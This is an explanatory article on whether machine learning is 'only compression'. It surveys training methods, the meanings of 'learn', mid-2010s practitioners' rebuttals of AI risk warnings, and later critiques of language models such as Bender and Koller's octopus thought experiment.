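# How the claim that machine learning is only compression has held up

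## What does it mean to say that machine learning only compresses data?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers give a computer examples of a task instead of writing out the steps for doing it. Photo search, fraud detection, machine translation and chatbots all use it. In the mid-2010s, a number of people who built or taught such systems said publicly that the name overstated what the programs did. They argued that the programs fitted functions to data, sorted data into classes or summarised it, that none of this was learning or thinking, and that fears about where it might lead were therefore misplaced. Critics made a related argument in the 2020s when they called the models behind chatbots "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models combine words by probability without reference to meaning. "Machine learning is only compression" is a convenient name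 for this family of claims, though many of the people who made them never used the word "compression".

"Compression" and "learn" each have more than one meaning in this dispute, and neither is easy to discuss without some idea of how a computer trains a model.

### Training a model on examples

People recognise a cat at a glance but don't consciously know the exact steps they follow, according to the introduction to *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook. Since nobody can write those steps down for a computer, the engineer picks a very flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and has the computer search for values that give the right answers on examples.

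The *Image classification* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook co-written by François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, works through a small example in which a model learns to tell cats from dogs. The training data is 2,000 correctly labeled photographs, half of each animal. The computer scales each photograph to 180 by 180 pixels and records three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each picture becomes a list of 97,200 numbers. The model is a neural network, a stack of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. The early layers respond to small local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones. The network has 1,569,089 parameters and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the picture shows, say, a dog.

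The parameters start out random, so the network's answers are no better than guesses. A loss function measures the error, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each parameter, an optimizer then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. The computer does this for a few dozen pictures at a time until it has gone through all 2,000, and in the textbook's run it makes fifty such passes. Training consists entirely of this loop, and the largest models are trained the same way, with more parameters and examples.

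It is easy to see why someone would call this compression. For each picture, 97,200 numbers go in and one comes out. The textbook's own image for a deep learning model, in the chapter *Mathematical building blocks*, is a sieve, with the layers as finer and finer filters. The sofa, the lighting and the colour of the collar fall away, and cat or dog remains. (The 2,000 training photographs do not themselves turn into one answer. They set the parameters, and the finished formula then turns any single picture, old or new, into a yes or a no.)

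The network labelled nearly 100% of its training photographs correctly by the end of training. On 1,000 photographs that the authors had held back, its accuracy peaked at around 80%, and the loss stopped improving after ten passes while the loss on the training photographs kept falling. The authors then tested the version saved at its best point on another 2,000 unseen photographs, and it scored 78.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

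Classifying unseen pictures correctly is generalisation. The gap between nearly 100% accuracy on the training pictures and about 80% on unseen ones is a sign of memorisation, meaning that the parameters had stored details of the training photographs that didn't help with any others. The network had plenty of room to do this, with almost 800 parameters per training photograph, whereas a list of all 2,000 cat-or-dog labels would fit into 250 bytes. More varied data favours generalisation. Training on randomly flipped, rotated and zoomed versions of the pictures, with one further guard against memorising, raised test accuracy to 83.9%. Starting from a network already trained on 1.4 million labelled images raised it to 98.5%. It helps that those images include many cats and dogs, but engineers also reuse such networks for tasks as different as identifying furniture.

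### Clustering, where nobody supplies the answers

Some critics in the mid-2010s pictured the whole field as a simpler procedure, clustering, which sorts data into groups without any labels. The best-known clustering method is k-means. Suppose an analyst wants to sort a shop's 1,000 customers into five groups by age and yearly spending. The computer places five centres among the data points, assigns each customer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its customers, and repeats the last two steps until no customer changes group. This reduces the total squared distance between the customers and their centres, but it may not find the best possible grouping.

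Each customer's record has now been reduced to a number from one to five. This is compression almost literally, since k-means comes from signal processing, where engineers use it to replace many possible values with a few representative ones. The algorithm only numbers the groups, so the analyst looks at them afterwards and decides that group three is students. The analyst also chose to have five groups. The data alone do not determine that number, because adding groups can always reduce the error, until every customer is in a separate group and the error is zero but nothing has been summarised. If this is all machine learning is, worrying about it does seem strange.

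### Predicting the next word

Somebody had to label the cats and dogs. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets most of its training without that labour, because ordinary text supplies its own answers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, use the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next one: in their illustration 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", and less for "your" and "that". Then the computer checks the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next:

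loss = −log p(next word)

If the word is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.2. If it is "that", which has a probability of 0.08, the loss is about 3.6. The optimizer adjusts the parameters as before, and the computer moves on to the next word. One text collection that Jurafsky and Martin describe has three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Predicting the next word well takes a good deal of knowledge. To complete "The square root of 4 is" a network needs some arithmetic, and to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf. It may also pick up a prejudice if it sees enough sentences in which a professor is "he". To produce text, the computer picks a word according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Two later training stages involve people again. In instruction tuning,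 developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they train it to favour whichever of two responses people preferred.

In a strict sense a language model is still a classifier. Classification means assigning an input to one of a fixed set of categories, and here the categories are the words of the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin also show that classification can be done by predicting the next word. To sort opinions about films into good and bad, one can give a language model the opinion and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Writing a correct answer to an exam question, one word at a time, is also a series of choices from a fixed list, so "it only classifies" may be true of a chatbot and still be little help in judging what it can do.

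### Sorting, storing and finding the rule

People who call machine learning compression may have any of three operations in mind, and these support very different conclusions.

One is sorting data into classes. This discards nearly everything, and nobody can rebuild a photograph from the word "dog".

Another meaning is storing data in a reduced form, as a JPEG or a zip file does, so that someone can recover it exactly or roughly. The cat-and-dog network takes up 5.99 megabytes, while its 2,000 training photographs would take up about 43 megabytes, judging by the average file size in their collection. If the parameters were just a shrunken copy of the photographs, the network could return only what people had put into it. The sizes alone don't establish whether this is so, because a small file might hold a blurred copy of every photograph, sharp copies of a few, or something else.

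The last is finding a short description of the regularities in the data. *How we solve problems we don't fully understand*, an undated post on a University of Illinois website, uses the example of an orbiting body's positions. A circle roughly fits them, and it takes three numbers to specify, two for the centre and one for the radius. These numbers stand in for any quantity of observations, and they also give the rest of the path, which nobody has observed. A polynomial with enough terms can also pass close to every observed point, but it doesn't capture the regularity in the data. Its coefficients mean nothing in particular, and it goes badly wrong soon after the observations stop.

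The dismissal is plausible if compression means sorting. A device that sorts pictures into two bins, both chosen by its designer, does not look like the start of anything alarming, and most of the celebrated systems of the early 2010s were roughly of that kind. The dismissal also has some support if compression means storage, at least in its claim that a model can produce nothing new. It has very little support if compression means finding regularities. Someone who replaces a long table of planetary positions with the equation of the orbit has compressed the table, and most people would call that a discovery. The equation also predicts new positions, and in information theory the same quantity measures how well a rule predicts data and how briefly the data can be described with it.

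This does not mean that trained networks find circles. The Illinois post likens them to the polynomial, as useful approximations that contain no model of the world, even if they fail less dramatically outside their data. Hooker and Hooker (2017) reached a similar view from the philosophy of science in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*. They called the output of a learning algorithm "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what exists or why. Whether that description fits depends on the particular network, and calling the network compression does not settle it.

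### Two meanings of "learn"

Engineers have a definition of learning that deliberately ignores what happens inside the machine. *Machine Learning* (Mitchell, 1997), a standard textbook, defines learning as improving with experience at some task. The formal version, which Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* gives in full, is that a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For the cat-and-dog network, T is labelling photographs, P is the share of unseen photographs it labels correctly, and E is the 2,000 labelled examples. P rose from about 50% to 78.6%, so the network learned by this definition.

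Learning in this sense is compatible with doing statistics. *Machine Learning Basics* (2018), a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, quotes a leading deep learning textbook's description of machine learning as "essentially a form of applied statistics" and gives Mitchell's definition on the next slide.

In the richer meaning, learning requires something inside the learner. A University of Minnesota Duluth lecture gives, alongside Mitchell's definition, one that describes learning as "constructing or modifying representations of what is being experienced". *Why I am bored by "Machine Learning" (and statistics)*, another post on the Illinois site, by someone who works in artificial intelligence, sets a stricter requirement. It accepts that computers find the model most like the data, but argues that they understand nothing, since they have no moment of insight and no view of the world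 for a new idea to fit into. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) adds a condition from the theory of knowledge. A person who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but has not learned the time, and a machine that computes a correct probability may likewise have been lucky. Plain luck is an unlikely explanation of the cat-and-dog score, since guessing would get about 1,000 of the 2,000 test pictures right, give or take a few dozen, and the network got about 1,570. It is harder to check whether the network has built representations of what it was shown, and it is not obvious what would count as understanding by the Illinois post's standard.

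A machine made of matchboxes shows how much the two meanings can differ. In *Machine Learning Explained* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how Donald Michie built it around 1960 to play noughts and crosses. Each of its 304 boxes represents an essentially different position and holds coloured beads that stand for moves. An operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After a loss, the operator throws away the beads drawn in that game. After a win, the operator puts each bead back with three more of the same colour. The machine's 1,087 parameters are its bead counts. Brooks simulated the machine and found that 4,000 games against a random opponent raised its share of wins from 59% to 86%.

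That is indisputably learning by Mitchell's definition, yet no box contains the idea of three in a row. What the beads in one box come to encode about completing a diagonal has no effect on the box for a similar position with a column. Brooks also tried a player that followed two rules children pick up quickly. It completed its own row if it could, otherwise blocked its opponent's, and played at random the rest of the time. It won 86% of its games against the same opponent without any training. Brooks concluded that "learning" is what Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word, one with many different meanings, and that it misleads people who apply what they know of human learning to machines.

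Many of the disputes about machine learning arise because people use words such as "learn" in different senses. Two people can agree on every fact about the matchboxes and still disagree about whether the machine learned. The dispute becomes factual when someone argues from one meaning to the other, for example by claiming that because these systems do not understand anything, there must be tasks they will never perform well. That conclusion may be right for matchboxes, where one can open the drawers and see what is missing, but for a network with billions of parameters it is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

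## What did practitioners argue in the mid-2010s?

In May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent ran an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that creating artificial intelligence would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They imagined machines that improved themselves, outsmarted financial markets and developed weapons people could not understand, and they asked whether anyone could control such machines at all. A data scientist answered the same day in insideHPC's *Stephen Hawking*, writing that the algorithms they used every day were simplistic and delicate and needed a lot of human supervision to be useful, and that the professors should "chill out" and read a good book on statistical learning.

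Similar exchanges continued over the next few years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more capable than people could be catastrophic if it pursued a goal its makers had specified badly. Elon Musk likened work on AI to summoning a demon. *No, AI Won't Kill Us All* (Bertolucci, 2015) reported that Bill Gates had also voiced concern by February 2015. By then, people who built machine learning systems for a living were responding in the technology press.

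The two camps overlapped. Russell was a leading AI researcher himself. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Bostrom, Hawking and Musk had signed the same open letter as Oren Etzioni, who became one of the most persistent critics of the warnings, and Yann LeCun, Geoff Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known figures in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). The letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, so a person could sign it without sharing Bostrom's fears.

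The practitioners' replies contain four claims, which the writers seldom separated:

- (a) Training only fits a function to data, sorts the data or summarises it.
- (b) That is not learning.
- (c) Such systems therefore stay within the narrow tasks that people set up for them.
- (d) They therefore won't do anything dangerous by themselves.

### What the systems of the time needed from people

Nearly everything that had impressed the public by 2016 depended on labelled examples. Ng (2016) explained this to executives in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, published in the Harvard Business Review that November. Andrew Ng had been the founding lead of the Google Brain research team and was then leading about 1,200 people working on AI at the Chinese search company Baidu. He wrote that almost all recent progress came from one type of system, which takes an input A and quickly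 produces a simple response B. A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

People had to produce those labels. According to *How a Machine Learns and Fails* (Pasquinelli, 2019), ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that researchers used to train image classifiers, took nine years of manual labelling. For self-driving cars, workers marked the road and the pedestrians in each picture.

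Ng's rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He accepted that a breakthrough might bring higher levels of intelligence, but saw no clear path to one.

### Old statistics on faster computers

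Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers, asked in 2015 what they thought about machines that think. In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, Bart Kosko (2015), a professor of electrical engineering and law at the University of Southern California, answered that machines approximate functions rather than think. His first example was a pocket calculator, whose square-root button turns 9 into 3. A well-trained neural network similarly turns a picture with your face in it into 1 and a picture without it into 0. Getting this even nearly right takes a huge amount of computation, but the network still only maps inputs to outputs.

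Kosko supported this by pointing to the age of the two algorithms he considered the most popular in the field. K-means clustering dates from the 1960s at the latest. Backpropagation, the calculation behind each adjustment of the cat-and-dog network's parameters, got its name in the 1980s and is at least a decade older. The change since then was in the speed of computers. He added that both algorithms are special cases of a standard statistical method called expectation-maximisation, or EM, "so any purported intelligence involved is just ordinary statistics after all".

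EM deals with data from which something is missing. Take the shop's customers again, and suppose that they fall into groups that nobody recorded. Call the data x, the missing group memberships z, and the description of the groups θ. The computer starts with a guess at θ and repeats two steps. It first works out how probable it is, under the current guess, that each customer belongs to each group. It then picks a new description:

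θ_new = the θ that maximises the average of log p(x, z | θ)

where the average runs over the possible memberships, weighted by the probabilities from the first step. No round can make the observed data less probable, so the computer climbs what Kosko called a hill of probability, and it usually stops at the top of the nearest hill, which may not be the highest. K-means is the version in which every customer belongs entirely to the nearest centre.

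Textbooks commonly relate k-means to EM in this way. They less often relate backpropagation to EM, but Kosko's picture of hill climbing doesn't depend on that connection. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, lowering the loss raises the probability, so a network learning to tell cats from dogs is also climbing a hill.

This is a fair description of training. But calling a trained system a function approximator or a classifier gives little idea of what it can do. Kosko expected the hilltops to "look ever more impressive and intelligent" as computers got faster, but he declined to call any of it thinking.

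Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had simulated the matchbox machine, disagreed with him about the history when answering the same Edge question. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) agreed that deep learning was an update to a thirty-year-old algorithm and relied on computing power and large data sets, but wrote that it also relied critically on new scientific innovations. Backpropagation had originally worked with only two or three layers, so engineers had to design the early processing by hand. The newer networks learned those steps as well, and did spectacularly better than the algorithms of three years before.

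Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor and one of the most respected authorities on machine learning, held a view closer to Kosko's. Gomes (2014) interviewed him for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. Jordan called deep learning largely a rebranding of neural networks, which dated back to the 1960s. A neuron in these networks is a weighted sum passed through a simple nonlinear formula, and statisticians had used the same arithmetic since the 1950s under the name logistic regression. He thought it was "patently false" that any of this was based on an understanding of the brain.

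Jordan objected on his laboratory's blog to the way the magazine presented the interview. Bob (2014), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, agreed with him and treated it as another case of a journalist getting science wrong. Gomes replied in the comments that he had the interview on tape, and that Jordan had corrected and approved everything except the headline and opening paragraph, which Jordan had not seen. He also quoted Jordan as accepting that the core of the article was "me in my own words". It therefore seems safe to treat the answers as Jordan's views, but not the words "delusions" and "boondoggles" that appear above them.

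Jordan's answers were mostly about a different danger, that people would believe in patterns that weren't there. The number of ways to combine the columns of a database grows exponentially with the number of columns. Suppose a hospital has twenty patients, some of whom have had heart attacks, and thirty yes-or-no facts about each. There are more than a billion ways to choose which facts to combine. If each combination gave a rule that guessed at random, about a thousand of the rules would still get all twenty patients right. Jordan wanted error bars on every prediction, and said that much of the machine learning literature left them out. He compared building such systems to putting up thousands of bridges without any science, and said many of the bridges would fall down.

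So Jordan accepted most of claim (a) but did not find it reassuring, because if a system only finds statistical patterns, that is a reason to worry about anyone who relies on it carelessly.

### Whether fitting a formula is learning

It is hard to find a prominent practitioner from the mid-2010s who said outright that machine learning isn't learning. Kosko wrote that backpropagation "learns from samples" and expected machines to get better at learning. Bengio said that a machine does improve itself, but slowly.

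A little later, in 2019, Andriy Burkov, who led a machine learning team at the research firm Gartner, stated bluntly that "machines don't learn". The line is from the preface to his book *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, which Decision Management Community quotes under the same title. Burkov explains that a typical learning machine finds a mathematical formula that produces the desired outputs from the training inputs. The formula also gives correct outputs for most other inputs if they come from the same statistical distribution as the training data or a similar one. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats should work on other photographs of cats, but perhaps not on drawings of them.

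That is a careful account of generalisation, and by Mitchell's definition it describes learning, so Burkov's denial must rest on some richer meaning of the word. Dan McQuillan made much the same denial at a symposium at Goldsmiths, University of London, in February 2018. In the passage that Pasquinelli uses as an epigraph, McQuillan said that machine learning does not really learn and "is simply mathematical minimisation". But minimising an error is how the machine arrives at its parameters, and the dispute is about whether that process amounts to learning.

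Brooks was more specific about what was missing. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he wrote that recent advances let machines distinguish classes of inputs and fit curves to data over time. A machine could "know" (his quotation marks) whether a picture showed a cat, but it did not know what being a cat is, how that differs from being a dog, or that cats and dogs are more like each other than either is like a salamander. It also could not explain how it knew something, or say what would follow if that thing were false. At least some of these abilities can be tested, which makes his complaint more useful than a dispute over the word "know".

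### Narrow tasks and who sets them up

Oren Etzioni, a professor at the University of Washington who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the fullest case that machine learning is narrow. His June 2016 Wired essay, "Deep learning isn't a dangerous magic genie. It's just math" (excerpted in UW CSE's *Oren Etzioni in Wired*), divided a learning system into six components and counted five of them as human work. By that count, the machine's "learning" is one step in a process that people design and supply.

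The celebrated case at the time was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go that March. Etzioni argued that AlphaGo could not even learn chess without extensive human labour. In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, he called it a fancy calculator that analyses Go positions instead of multiplying and dividing, and said that it couldn't explain its moves and didn't know it had won.

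That October, in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni said that no program could pick up a book, read a chapter and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60%, even with only the multiple-choice questions counted. Etzioni explained that the better programs made educated guesses from statistics. Asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could choose the bat because "iron" appears near "electricity" in large collections of documents far more often than "plastic" does.

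Etzioni provided good evidence about the state of the field in 2016. He set a public test, reported the score, and explained how a program could get a question right without understanding it. But a test of that kind can't show how far the same approach would go with more text and larger networks.

Bengio, who headed a large deep learning group at the University of Montreal, took a similar view of current systems. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, a January interview for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2016) asked him whether an AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that "it's not how AI is built these days". He said a machine acquires information painstakingly from millions of examples and improves very slowly, in very specialised ways. People and animals don't need the world labelled for them, and he thought the field was "missing something big". His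 own laboratory was working on learning without labels, though he doubted it would soon yield a product. He also wanted to combine deep learning with older work on reasoning and logic.

Unlike Etzioni, Bengio traced the narrowness to particular gaps in the science, and he was trying to close them. Jordan didn't think the narrowness was permanent either. He told Gomes that technologies typically start in a limited domain and gradually spread, as speech recognition had gone from single words to whole sentences. He expected people to eventually hold natural conversations with the devices around them.

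Brooks argued that people were wrong to infer broader competence from any single success by a machine. When a person labels a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy", we can safely assume that the person also knows where the baby is and roughly how to pick it up. An algorithm that produces the same label may have none of that competence, and could also apply it to a collage of baby parts.

I think most readers would agree that Brooks was right about the inference, but his other example complicates his argument. He wrote that chess programs on ordinary laptops outplayed every human champion without knowing that they were playing something called chess. If a machine can reach superhuman performance at chess without competence in his sense, it might do so in other tasks, one after another or several at once.

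### Fears about what the code might do

Daniel Gutierrez, a practising data scientist and the managing editor of the trade site insideBIGDATA, argued from personal experience in the site's January 2016 article *Dispelling the Killer AI Myth*. He wrote that he had programmed neural networks for clients and stared at the code that makes them work, and that he could not conceive of it suddenly "jump[ing] the tracks" and making its own path in the world. He argued that the network in a self-driving car would have to write a complicated new killer algorithm on the spot to steer into oncoming traffic because it wanted to kill the passenger. He recommended that worried readers take Ng's online course, and said their fears would then fade.

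Much of this argument was about who was entitled to speak. Gutierrez noted that Hawking, Musk, Gates and the software pioneer Bill Joy had no direct experience of machine learning, and claimed that nobody deeply involved in the field supported their view. The claim was wrong when he wrote it, since Russell had co-written the article in The Independent. Experience of writing the code also counts for less than it seems to. The code Gutierrez had stared at runs the training loop and the arithmetic of the layers, and it is short and does stay the same. But a trained network's response to a particular picture depends on its parameters, which nobody writes and which reading the code won't reveal.

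A commenter who claimed to be a reasonably prominent AI researcher objected on different grounds, arguing that people tend to say something can't be done when they don't see how to do it. The commenter said that the engineers who made computer chips had been the most vocal in wrongly predicting that chips would soon stop improving. Gutierrez replied by asking how R or Python code could suddenly become self-aware. Another reader suggested that somebody else might write code meant to cause trouble, and Gutierrez answered that this would be hacking, and so human interference.

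Like Gutierrez, Akli Adjaoute, the founder of a company that sold fraud-detection software, tied danger to consciousness. He asked Bertolucci how a program that only analysed data "with zeros and ones" could be self-aware. But the warnings didn't depend on consciousness. Bostrom's argument concerned machines that pursue a badly chosen goal, which a machine can do without feeling anything. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Etzioni, complained that he had disputed Bostrom's survey of experts without addressing Bostrom's explanation of the danger, which had made his book influential.

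One of Etzioni's arguments did not depend on consciousness. In a passage that Gutierrez quotes, he wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", as though a clever enough computer would automatically form its own goals. AlphaGo had a narrow kind of intelligence and no autonomy, but we expect the two to come together because people have both. Brooks described a machine with autonomy but little intelligence. He thought the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from the company he had co-founded, was perhaps the most wilful robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around the furniture and circles over a dirty patch until the patch is clean, but it doesn't know that people or houses exist.

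The Roomba supports Etzioni's claim that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and shows that engineers can add autonomy even to a very simple device. Whether intelligent programs keep to their assigned tasks therefore depends partly on what people connect them to. In 2014, Brooks gave a practical reason not to worry about this. Hardly anyone was trying to give a Roomba the knowledge of Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, because the technical difficulties were enormous and nobody yet knew what the benefits would be.

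All of these people thought that AI could do harm. Bengio worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. Etzioni raised discrimination in lending, where a program that never sees an applicant's race may use the postcode as a stand-in. Michael Littman of Brown University, another of the experts whom Gutierrez quoted against the "killer AI myth", mentioned trading algorithms crashing the economy and power grids overreacting and cutting off large parts of the population. In both of Littman's examples, software does something dangerous without a person directing each step, but he dismissed the idea of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us".

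### The missing premises

Set side by side, the writers agree less than their shared impatience with Hawking and Musk suggests.

| Who | (a) Only fits, sorts or summarises | (b) Not learning | (c) Stays in narrow tasks | (d) Not dangerous by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosko | Yes | No, he says networks learn | Expects ever richer pattern recognition | Yes |
| Jordan, interviewed by Gomes | Largely | Not argued | For now, with gradual widening | Not argued |
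| Brooks, in Robohub | Yes, of deep learning | Doubts that it "knows" things | Yes | Yes, most likely for centuries |
| Gutierrez, in insideBIGDATA | Takes it for granted | Not argued | Implied | Yes |
| Bengio, interviewed by Knight | Not in those words | No, but unlike human learning | For now | Worries more about misuse |
| Etzioni, in Scientific American and Wired | Yes, "just math" | Not argued | Yes, for decades | Yes, for decades or centuries |
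| Burkov, quoted by Decision Management Community | Yes | Yes | Reliable only on similar data | Not addressed |

Nobody in the table clearly asserts all four claims, and none of the claims follows from the one before it without another premise. "It only fits functions" implies "it does not learn" only if learning is something other than getting better at a task by fitting functions. Kosko held as firmly as anyone that machine learning only fits functions, but he did not add that premise.

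The argument that a system must stay narrow because it doesn't really learn assumes that broad ability requires real learning. Brooks's chess programs make that assumption doubtful. A better argument for narrowness, which doesn't depend on whether the system learns, is that people had to choose each task and label the examples for it. This argument was strong for as long as that remained true. It would weaken if researchers found a way to train on unlabelled material, which Bengio was trying to do.

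The last step, that a narrow machine is safe, depends on the premise that only a machine with broad abilities or a will of its own can do serious harm unaided. Littman's power grid is a counterexample. The premise is more plausible for the catastrophes Bostrom had in mind, since a program that can only play Go cannot cause one. Even then, the argument also depends on nobody giving a more capable program a goal and the means to act on it.

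"It's not how AI is built these days" is a statement about January 2016, and it is grounds for reassurance about later decades only if later systems are built in much the same way. Kosko was unusual in stating that assumption explicitly, calling it "a good bet" that tomorrow's thinking machines would look a lot like today's.

### Predictions that time could test

Several of the writers committed themselves to something that others could check, or described the present in a way that invited checking later.

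- Jordan, October 2014: a "big-data winter" would arrive within two to five years, with money for data analysis hard to get. A proper engineering approach to the errors would take decades.
- Brooks, November 2014: malevolent AI was nothing to worry about for the next few hundred years. With spectacular luck, there might be AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and it probably wouldn't be aware of people in any serious way.
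- Kosko, 2015: future machines would be "old algorithms running on faster computers".
- Gutierrez, January 2016: a neural network's code would not leave the tracks that its programmers had laid and make a path of its own.
- Bengio, January 2016: machines were still far from being able to read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would.
- Etzioni, June 2016: AlphaGo could not learn chess without extensive human labour.
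- Etzioni, October 2016: human-level AI was at least 25 years away, which means 2041 at the earliest, and the existential risks that Musk talked about were decades off, if not centuries.
- Ng, November 2016: AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

These claims differ a lot in how easy they are to score. Jordan gave a deadline for the winter he predicted. Bengio described an ability that is easy to recognise, but he put no date on "far". Ng's rule covers only what AI can do, so a machine that managed an hour-long task would not refute it, though a reader could easily have taken one second as the limit. The outcome of Kosko's bet depends largely on how different an algorithm has to be to count as new. He could also win it even if machines did not stay narrow, because he never said that old algorithms on fast enough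 computers would be limited to the old tasks.

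## How did the argument change when language models arrived?

Between 2017 and 2020 the critics became more precise about what they thought deep learning lacked. François Chollet wrote on the Keras blog in July 2017 that a deep learning model is "just" a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations. In the cat-and-dog example from his textbook, each photograph is a point in a space of 97,200 dimensions, and training finds a way to stretch and fold that space until the cats lie in one region and the dogs in another. Chollet argued that such a model copes with new points only if they lie close to points it has already seen. He also predicted that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the program, even with millions of descriptions paired with the source code engineers had written for them. Language models now do this routinely, so his forecast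 was wrong, but his description was right, since their layers still apply continuous geometric transformations.

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten limits of deep learning. Marcus wrote that, among other problems, deep learning needs enormous amounts of data, transfers poorly from one task to another, struggles to infer what a text leaves unstated, and cannot tell a cause from a correlation. He wanted to combine it with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

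Judea Pearl, who had won the Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, told Quanta Magazine that year that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". His argument was that fitting curves to data isn't enough to answer causal questions. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, and a program can learn from weather records to predict one from the other. But the records don't show what would happen if somebody pushed the needle down by hand. Answering that takes an experiment or an assumption about what causes what, which more records of the same kind can't provide.

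Kosko and Gutierrez had pointed to how simple the machinery was, while Pearl pointed to information missing from the data, which a larger machine could not restore. The best-known criticism of language models has the same form as Pearl's argument.

Critics needed a new argument once language models arrived. The best reason to expect narrow systems had been that people had to choose the tasks and label the examples. Language models needed far less of this work, and by 2019 a single network could summarise, translate and answer questions with little or no extra training for each task. It was much harder to call that network a narrow tool, so the dispute moved to whether it understood any of the words.

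### Meaning as a link to something outside language

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a model trained only on text could not learn meaning. They objected to papers and news stories that credited models such as Google's BERT with "understanding" or "comprehension". The argument had begun as a long quarrel on Twitter in 2018, which the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts.

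Much depends on their definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. Somebody who says "Open the window!" has a particular window in mind and wants the listener to do something about it. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

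M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which somebody can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand is to work out i from e. Linguists also speak of conventional meaning, which stays constant whoever is speaking. Bender and Koller treated it as a second relation, C, between expressions and their standing meanings. Standing meanings must also connect to something beyond language, because it has to be possible to check whether a sentence is true against a model of the world.

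The argument goes like this:

1. Meaning, on either definition, links expressions to things that are not language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. The data therefore show one end of the relation, which is too little to work out what lies at the other end.
4. So a system that learns only from such data cannot learn meaning, however much of it there is.

A person who knows no Chinese and owns only a Chinese dictionary is in a similar position, since every definition is also in Chinese. Bender and Koller took that comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

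Almost all the disagreement is about step 3. People write about a world that has a structure, and traces of that structure end up in the text. Similarly, a table of distances between towns contains only names and numbers, but someone can draw an accurate map from it alone, without knowing which way is north or what a town is. Bender and Koller accepted a version of this. They wrote that a model trained on form learns "some reflection of meaning", and that this is very useful in applications. But they denied that a reflection could ever be enough, and used a thought experiment about an octopus to explain why.

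### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A types. Then he cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

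Small talk goes well, because chat about the day is mostly social and only needs to be coherent. Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he has noticed that B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!" He sends that, and A is satisfied. According to Bender and Koller, A supplies all the meaning in this reply, since she assumes that English sentences come from someone with something to say. Finally a bear attacks A. She has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and O has nothing useful to tell her.

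Bender and Koller tried the last scene of their thought experiment on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They typed that a bear was chasing them and they had only sticks, and asked what to do. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt that cast the adviser as a survivalist produced suggestions such as punching the bear with a stick and running to the store.

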